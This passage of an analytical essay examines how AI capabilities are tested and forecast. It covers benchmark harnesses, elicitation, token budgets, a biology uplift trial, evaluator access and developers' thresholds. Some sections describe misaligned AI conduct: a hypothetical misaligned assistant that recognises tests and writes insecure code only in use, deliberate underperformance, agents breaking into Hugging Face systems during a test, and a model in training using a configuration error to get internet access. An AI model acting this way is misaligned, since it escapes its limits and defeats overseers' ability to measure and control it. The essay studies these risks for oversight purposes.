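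The ARC Prize Foundation tested HRM on hidden puzzles within about two months. HRM scored 32 per cent on the first version of the test and 2 per cent on the second. GPT-4o, a far larger language model, had scored about 5 per cent on the first. A team that relied on this test could measure the new design without having predicted it.

The foundation then changed parts of the system to find out what produced the score, and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). When a transformer of similar size replaced the two modules, it came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. The rounds of refinement mattered much more, with the first extra round adding 13 points. Most of the remaining performance came from training on many altered copies of the example pairs from the puzzles HRM later had to solve.

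The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) supports this account. Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters and kept the refinement. The foundation measured TRM at 40 per cent on the first version and about 6 per cent on the second, higher than HRM on both. Anyone who credited HRM's two-speed design and forecast more such designs would have based the forecast on the wrong feature.

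These networks could take the test because its questions and answers are grids of numbers, but they couldn't take it the way a language model does. HRM learns a separate label for each puzzle, so it can attempt only puzzles whose examples were in its training data. The foundation therefore had to train it on the hidden puzzles' examples first. HRM couldn't have attempted METR's suite, because every task begins with written instructions and most require tools.

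### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's Standard harness, which treats models from all developers alike, and 99.9 per cent on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long game.

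The 37-point difference is larger than Claude Opus 5's entire score in July. The foundation uses the Standard figure to compare models, which is sensible as long as the models work in similar ways. But if a developer trains a model to condense its own notes as it goes, a shared harness that manages notes differently will make the model look weaker than it is in use. The higher figure is closer to what OpenAI's customers could get from a similar set-up, but it can't be compared with another model's score unless that model gets an adapter too.

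METR has seen the same effect on a smaller scale. When it moved its original tasks to new evaluation software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but a paired comparison showed that o3 and GPT-4o did score higher with the old software.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a name for what these comparisons need. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to:

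P(result | ability, group) = P(result | ability)

A mathematics exam in difficult English lacks this property if people who are new to the language score lower than native speakers who are equally good at mathematics. For AI systems, the groups being compared are model types.

A small fault in the interface can break invariance. Suppose two types of model are equally good at programming, but 2 per cent of the second type's tool calls fail because the harness requires a different format, and one failed call ruins a task. The second type would succeed about 90 per cent as often as the first on tasks with 5 calls, but only 13 per cent as often on tasks with 100 calls. Its time horizon would be far shorter, and readers of the chart would conclude that it was bad at long tasks.

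ARC-AGI doesn't meet the requirement across the systems tested so far. A language model that scores 32 per cent has solved puzzles that were new to it, using a few examples in the prompt. HRM got the same score after training on altered copies of those examples, and it can't solve puzzles introduced after training, so the language model is much more useful for new problems. The comparison is fairer among language models on a common harness, though Astra's results show how much a harness can hide.

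The time horizon is harder to judge, because tasks that take people the same amount of time may not be equally hard for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for very different tasks, but notes that AI systems fail at some simple spatial problems that people solve in moments, and quickly complete other tasks that would take people extremely long. A new type of model could have different exceptions. One trained mainly on video might solve the spatial problems easily but have difficulty with short pieces of code.

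METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need for it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead fitted a flexible curve to METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also warn that there is no reason for longer tasks to follow the roughly straight line found so far.

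This finding concerns different levels of ability, not different types of model. Nguyen and Fithian give each task a single difficulty for all 26 systems, so their analysis assumes invariance between types and can't test it. The trend also depends on this assumption. Kwa and colleagues trust the doubling time more than individual horizons because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon together. If different tasks were easy for a new type, its horizon error would differ from the other models', and the trend could show a jump or a slowdown that hadn't happened.

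A direct check would pair models of different types that have similar overall scores, then compare their success on each task. Very different patterns of success would count against invariance. Such pairs are hard to find because new types usually arrive as stronger models. Small reasoning models would help, since some are no better overall than large models without reasoning training. However, METR left some models out of its January revision because they were far from the frontier when they were released.

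METR can run the horizon test without knowing a model's type, but it considers the type when interpreting the result. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and called the model a low-risk improvement, partly because it had "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives".

### Reusing a test for a new model type

Most of the tasks can be reused for a new type of model. When METR enlarged its suite, it removed only 15 of the original 170 tasks, though it revised 53 others or their time estimates. Many of the changes fixed confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes a model could exploit. Human baselines can be reused too, since the time a person needs for a task doesn't depend on which AI system attempts it. But evaluators have to estimate again how well human time predicts difficulty for the new type.

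The interface and harness need the most rebuilding. METR didn't repeat the tests of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in its January revision, partly because those models would have needed significant changes to the software that lets them call tools. For each current model, METR picks a harness using a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on every test task. People review the attempts that look like cheating. This process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A team could reasonably publish results from both a common harness and one adapted to the model, and report the difference as part of the result.

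Improving models eventually exceed the suite's difficulty range, whether or not the model type changes. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) supplemented its suite with five other tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Extending the human baselines takes a lot of time. The timed attempts for the original suite took 2,529 hours, and thirty new tasks of 40 hours each, with four people attempting each one, would take 4,800 hours.

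## What a failed test can show

If a model completes a 40-hour task without cheating, it has the ability to do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out all of the model's abilities.

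Chance makes failures even harder to interpret. If a model succeeds at a task 1 per cent of the time, testers who try it 20 times have an 82 per cent chance of seeing only failures, while someone who tries it 500 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. The extra attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which one worked, which is easy when the output is a program that either runs or doesn't, but hard when it is medical advice.

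### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

The best-known example of a misleading failure comes from a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo scored 5 per cent. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran the same model with different software around it, and it scored 71 per cent with one attempt at each task and 100 per cent with ten. The table shows their results for two OpenAI models, including their repeat of the original test.

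| Model | Original set-up, 1 attempt | Original set-up, 20 attempts | New software, 1 attempt | New software, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |

These are average scores with partial credit, so a score of 20 per cent doesn't mean that a model solved a fifth of the tasks. In the repeat of the original test, every success was partial, and Glazunov and Brand expected scores to level off at around 50 per cent however many attempts they allowed.

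The original set-up also made the two models look equally weak, with scores of 1 and 2 per cent, but only GPT-4 Turbo could make good use of the new software. The gain from better elicitation therefore depends on the model, so testers can't correct an old score by adding a fixed amount.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), when GPT-4 was new. They measured each by its "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

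| Type of improvement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts and maths | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Surrounding software | An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
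| Choosing among answers | A second model picks the best of 100 | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. At the growth rates that Shah and colleagues cited, effective compute grows fivefold in about eight months. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains also applied to only one kind of task, whereas extra training tends to help with nearly everything.

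The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have built several of these methods into ordinary training. A reasoning model works step by step without being asked, so prompting it to do so adds less than it used to. Barnett and Thiergart think future models' capabilities may be easier to elicit for this reason, though they call the prediction very uncertain.

### Longer runs

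More recent work has looked at how much computation a model gets during the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models. They raised the token limit, had the models summarise earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit up to 999 answers to each task.

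| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
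| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the token limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, by contrast, a limit more than 600 times higher made almost no difference.

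The method favors the models by counting a task as solved if any submitted answer is right, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. In half the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A user with no way to check answers would see a gain closer to 9 points.

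Longer runs make the biggest difference to tests of long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person needs. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore stops the agent on the longest tasks first. On AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, the best recent models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, since AISI says the longest task is 12 hours long.

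The token limit also affects forecasts. For models released over the past year, the trend in these horizons was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A forecaster who extended the trend from tests with the smaller budget would have underestimated both the current horizons and their rate of growth.

Testers can check whether their budget limit was too low by looking at how the score changes near the end of the run. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2 to get the gain per tenfold increase. If the score rises from 40 to 41 per cent during the last doubling, the rate is 3.3 points per tenfold increase. They treat a rate below 1 point as a sign that the curve is levelling off. A level curve is better evidence of inability than a single low score, but it is weak evidence of what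 the model could achieve with different tools or prompts.

Running such tests is affordable for one task, but reliable results need several runs on each of many tasks, which is expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only after the token limit went from 10 million to 50 million.

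### Training that comes after the test

Testers could have used all of these methods at the time, at least in principle, but nobody can test a model with a training method that doesn't exist yet.

Reasoning models show how much a new training method can raise test scores. When FrontierMath came out, leading models scored below 2 per cent. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, OpenAI soon reported 25 per cent for its reasoning model o3. OpenAI ran that test itself, with access to the benchmark and much more computation per question, so reasoning training doesn't account for the whole increase. But outside testers had not achieved a similar score with the earlier models, using any prompt or tool available to them.

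This is a particular problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. DeepSeek, for instance, had already published V3's weights when it turned that model into R1. A team that had judged V3 too weak to be dangerous would have tested it without reasoning training. Once DeepSeek described its method, others could apply similar training to their copies of V3. The developer of a closed model can retest it and restrict access if necessary, but nobody can recall downloaded weights.

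Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protections at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous. The buffer has to be large enough to cover later improvements, so choosing its size requires a forecast. Past gains from prompts and tools give some idea of how large it should be, but they would have been a poor guide to the gains from reasoning training.

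Open Philanthropy asks which advances should lead evaluators to retest a released model. One sensible trigger would be a new training method that greatly improves a similar model. Evaluators could then apply the method to the older model and repeat the tests it had failed. They would need to keep those tests working and watch for changes in training as well as new models.

An outdated result can also affect the assessment of later models. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers sometimes clear a new model by showing that it is weaker than one they already consider safe. If new training methods have made the older model more dangerous, the comparison is no longer reassuring.

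### The biology trial

Researchers can also measure what people achieve with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

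Hong and colleagues randomly divided the participants into two groups. One could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off. The study mainly compared how many people in each group completed the three core tasks.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
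| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial found no significant benefit but did not rule out a large one. The ratio between the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent range from 0.24 to 2.62. The internet group had five successes, so the other group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

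The researchers then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored, but the steps aren't independent, because someone who gets through an early step is more likely to reach a later one.

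The design would work for any type of model, since it counts what people complete in a laboratory, but the results reflect the models of mid-2025. Those models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The result could be different with a newer model that made fewer mistakes, or with participants who had more practice using models. Developers had already released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published the trial in February 2026.

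### Models that recognise tests

Every test relies on a model behaving during testing much as it will in use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare the danger that it won't to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected a test and temporarily reduced emissions. The software made the test useless without any understanding or wishes of its own.

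Suppose a coding assistant has a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant does so 1 per cent of the time, it would pass 1,000 tests in a row with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the assistant passes them all, the probability that it is misaligned falls from 50 per cent to less than 1 in 20,000.

The calculation changes if a misaligned assistant recognises every test and writes secure code until the tests are over. Both kinds of assistant would then pass, so the odds would stay even. If the misaligned assistant recognised 90 per cent of the tests, only 100 tests would provide any evidence, and an assistant that passed them all would still have about a 27 per cent chance of being misaligned.

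Some current models can recognise tests to some extent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found signals in each that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. Other work it reviews suggests that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A negative result from a model that recognises tests is therefore still evidence, though weaker.

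*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might instead behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. For tests of ability, though, the main worry is a model that deliberately does worse than it can. A success still proves ability even if the model knew it was being tested.

One possible remedy is to train the model on the task, which can bring out an ability it had been holding back. Barnett and Thiergart note that this works only if people can supply good examples. Nobody can write them for a task that is beyond human ability.

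### What evaluators need access to

Outside evaluators often can't use this remedy, because developers don't let them train the model. Some also get very little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside groups had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access so that developers and evaluators can be clear about what a test could find.

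| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sending requests and reading responses, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Some internal values, such as token probabilities | Substantial | A large increase in ability |
| 3 | Full access to internal values, and the ability to fine-tune | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

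Even at the first level, developers can make a negative result more convincing by providing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because evaluators may otherwise mistake a refusal for inability. The chain of thought can also help evaluators tell refusal from inability. Token probabilities make estimates less noisy, and fine-tuning lets evaluators look for abilities that prompts don't reveal.

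Information about training data and the developer's own test results helps evaluators find gaps in their plans. More time lets them fix faulty software, repeat tests and design new ones for the specific model. The longest assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe take more than 20 working days.

Deeper access takes up developers' staff time and increases the risk of leaks, and evaluators may be able to work out details of a secret architecture from token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

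The first level suits a model-agnostic test best. Of the deeper methods, fine-tuning should carry over to a new architecture more easily than interpretability tools, because it only needs a model that can learn from examples.

### Doing better than attackers

To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators don't need to find the upper limit of a model's abilities, as long as they get more out of it than likely attackers would. The biology trial applies this idea, because its participants stood in for inexperienced attackers and the result depended on what they could get from the models.

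This reply is strongest for a closed model with well-protected weights and attackers who have little money or expertise. Even then, evaluators must use at least as much computation as an attacker would. In AISI's tests of simulated cyberattacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and AISI notes that this took no particular technical skill. An amateur with a few hundred dollars could therefore outdo an expert evaluator who set a low token limit.

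The reply is weaker when the attacker is a government. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can't easily find out what a state could achieve, because the information is secret. A state might have little use for a model less capable than its own experts, unless it could use the model to automate attacks on a much larger scale.

If someone publishes or steals the weights, attackers have years to try training methods that didn't exist when evaluators tested the model. The reply doesn't apply at all to a system acting on its own.

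## How developers and laws combine tests and forecasts

Legislators and developers need rules for which models get extra scrutiny and when, and they can't wait until evaluators know the upper limit of a model's abilities. Most of these rules use either test results or the amount of computation used to train the model.

### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) says the current definition covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which at the time included every leading model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

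The corrected Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of what these numbers mean. The table assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla.

| Training operations | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 |
| 10²⁵ (European Union) | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.91 |
| 10²⁶ (California) | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 1.88 |

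The lower two rows extrapolate well beyond the models used to fit the law. A compute threshold relies on two regularities: loss falls as computation grows, and models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will use before they start it, so regulators can apply the threshold in advance, whatever the architecture.

Training a model of a given ability takes less computation every year. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that once took 10²⁵, and a threshold still set at 10²⁵ would miss the new model.

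Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than the previous paradigm needed. DeepSeek's R1, for example, reused V3's pretraining. Computation during use doesn't count towards the training total, even though AISI's longer runs greatly extended the best models' time horizons.

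Compute thresholds therefore work better for deciding who has to test their models than for judging which models are dangerous.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's framework instead defines thresholds by what a model can do in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that improves AI itself. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" level. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

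- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company complies with European and Californian law, confirms that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

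Capability tests need a model to test, so their results can come too late for safeguards that should be in place during development.

The results can also be uncertain in both directions. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as only a lower bound on what a model can do. A high score isn't conclusive either, because most of the automated tests measure proxies. OpenAI says some of them can help rule out a capability but can't establish that a model has it. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

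OpenAI has also urged Congress to adopt capability-based requirements, including testing standards and independent assessments, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

### What triggers a test

Early frameworks combined the two kinds of threshold by using growth in computation to decide when to run capability tests. They measured this growth in effective compute, which also accounts for improvements in algorithms. If a developer doubles its training computation and makes its algorithms twice as efficient, effective compute increases fourfold.

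According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the first version of the framework committed OpenAI to testing at least every time effective compute doubled. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. If effective compute grows elevenfold a year, it doubles in about three and a half months and quadruples in about seven.

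*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favors the shorter interval. It cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, and infers that an increase of threefold or less could change a model's risks. Results from the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues support this concern. The method usually gave warning only when emergence was less than a fourfold increase in compute away, so a developer testing only at fourfold increases could easily have missed it.

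Both companies have since changed their triggers. The table compares the main rules in the latest versions described here. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates Google DeepMind's version 3.0 to September 2025.

| Developer | What triggers an assessment | Role of forecasts | Margin before a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Regular Risk Reports, with further analysis for a "significantly more capable" model | Not needed for the trigger | No fixed figure in the trigger |
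| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold | Help decide whether to test during development | No fixed figure, but safeguards work starts once a model seems likely to cross |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Repeated early-warning tests | Expected progress before the next test affects the alert level | Alert thresholds below the critical level |

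Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February and revised it again in April. According to an outside summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, if a model is significantly more capable than those in the previous Risk Report, Anthropic must now publish a discussion of how its capabilities change the risks.

The "significantly more capable" rule works better for new model types than a rule based on effective compute. Calculating effective compute requires an established trend that relates compute to ability, and a new type may not follow it. However, the "significantly more capable" rule gives outsiders no number to check. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the Risk Reports are valuable for their transparency but still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

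OpenAI's trigger is also broad, covering every leading model the company plans to release, agents substantially more capable than earlier ones, and changes to an existing model's deployment, such as publishing its weights. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Google DeepMind's governance councils review and approve a response plan when one of the company's models reaches an alert threshold.

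The clearest combination of tests and forecasts is in a template that METR wrote for developers behind the frontier, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. A developer that adopted it would:

1. Test its models on inexpensive benchmarks and fit scaling laws to the results.
2. Use the laws to estimate how much training compute would take a model past each threshold, and share the estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months.
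3. Once a model passed one of these thresholds, begin more thorough tests, and repeat them at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.
4. Before scaling up further, obtain outside approval for a written argument that the next model won't cross a dangerous threshold without the right protections.

The template is only an example and leaves many of the scores and thresholds blank, so it doesn't show how well the forecasts would work in practice.

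Developers can also act on a simpler forecast. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI reported that its models' cybersecurity scores had risen up to November 2025. It expected the trend to continue and began planning as though each new model could reach the High level. This planning didn't require OpenAI to predict a model's architecture. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

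### Forecasting duties in the EU Code

European rules go further by calling for dates. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a way to comply with the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter describe it as a voluntary tool.

Companies that sign the Code must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies can draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainty.

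Signatories must also gather "model-independent information" about each risk. The Code's examples include expert interviews, records of past incidents, the capabilities of other companies' models, and forecasts of trends in algorithms, computation, data and energy. Signatories must use this information when designing their tests. For example, a company that expected the computation used to run models to grow quickly could set higher token limits.

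The Code requires signatories to describe their model's architecture and training in general terms, the techniques they plan to use over the next six months, and how their future models may differ in capabilities and behaviour. They must also reassess their safety framework if a change in how they develop models could make the risks unacceptable. This forecasting is much easier than the wager between Frankle and Rush because each company is predicting its own plans, not which model type will lead the industry.

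The required safety margin varies because it must account for improvements after the test, poor elicitation, safeguards that fail, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A company that had repeatedly underestimated its models would therefore need a larger margin.

For now, outsiders can't easily check the accuracy of these forecasts. Signatories give the full framework to the EU's AI Office, while OpenAI's public summary contains risk tiers but no estimated dates. Publishing estimates after their dates have passed would create a useful record and reveal little about current plans.

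### How much warning a margin gives

A simple calculation converts a margin in capability into time. Suppose the dangerous level is *g* times the level at which a warning appears, and capability doubles every *T* months. Then:

lead time = *T* × log₂(*g*)

For example, a warning might appear when models can complete four-hour tasks, while the danger begins at 16 hours. Then *g* is 4, and capability has to double twice. The table uses doubling times of 89 days, seven months, and one value in between. The 89-day and seven-month values are close to METR's estimates for time horizons since 2024 and since 2019, respectively.

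| Doubling time | Lead time | Lead time if a new model type doubles capability at once |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 6 months | About 3 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |

These illustrative figures assume steady growth and a known danger level, and real dangers may not depend on time horizons in this way.

The sudden doubling covers one of the two doublings between warning and danger, so it halves each lead time. A fourfold jump would leave no warning. With a wider margin of *g* = 16, a doubling would shorten the lead time by only a quarter, but the developer would have to start preparing much earlier, perhaps for a danger that never arrived.

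If tests are six months apart, the wait for the next one could use up all the lead time in the table's first row.

### OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra

Seven months after OpenAI released its first model rated High in cybersecurity, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. The decisions it made during those months show how a developer applies a capability threshold under pressure.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to secure its research systems. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in Astra's programming and cybersecurity skills. Based on these tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that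 it could not rule out the Critical level.

OpenAI tightened its controls before it had a definite answer. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

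OpenAI took until 1 September to reach a firm conclusion, which it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but its training data might have included those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

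A perfect benchmark score did not settle the question, so OpenAI needed new tasks and expert work, which took 25 days from the first announcement. Because OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out", stricter controls were in place for some of that time.

OpenAI was less prepared than it had expected to be. In the 2025 version of its framework, it said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt further development of a Critical cybersecurity model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI was still introducing its stricter security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was only then rewriting the framework.

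Some Astra training continued under the new controls. This may not have broken the rule, since OpenAI hadn't yet declared the model Critical. But OpenAI wrote in its governance framework, published in May, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. It judged that the safeguards were by then sufficient for release, though only a small group of testers would at first have access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

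The warning at the High level gave OpenAI about seven months, but it still had to slow its training to put the protections in place. With better forecasts, OpenAI might have written the Critical standards sooner, but those forecasts would have needed to predict cybersecurity skill. Knowing that Astra would have a looped architecture would have helped much less.

### Safety cases and limits on perplexity

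On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 28 September, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

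Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because new abilities can emerge at each level of capability. A safety case for continuing a training run has to include a forecast, because the evidence comes from the current model and the conclusion is about a later version. It therefore has the problems Barnett and Thiergart identified with using tests of current models to judge future ones.

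By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' safeguards and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access.

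OpenAI has since proposed another kind of threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a plan by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit. The limits would be based on perplexity and other evaluations.

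Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 1.39 has a perplexity of 4, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity would account for better algorithms and data. A developer can also forecast a model's perplexity from smaller models, as OpenAI successfully did for GPT-4's loss.

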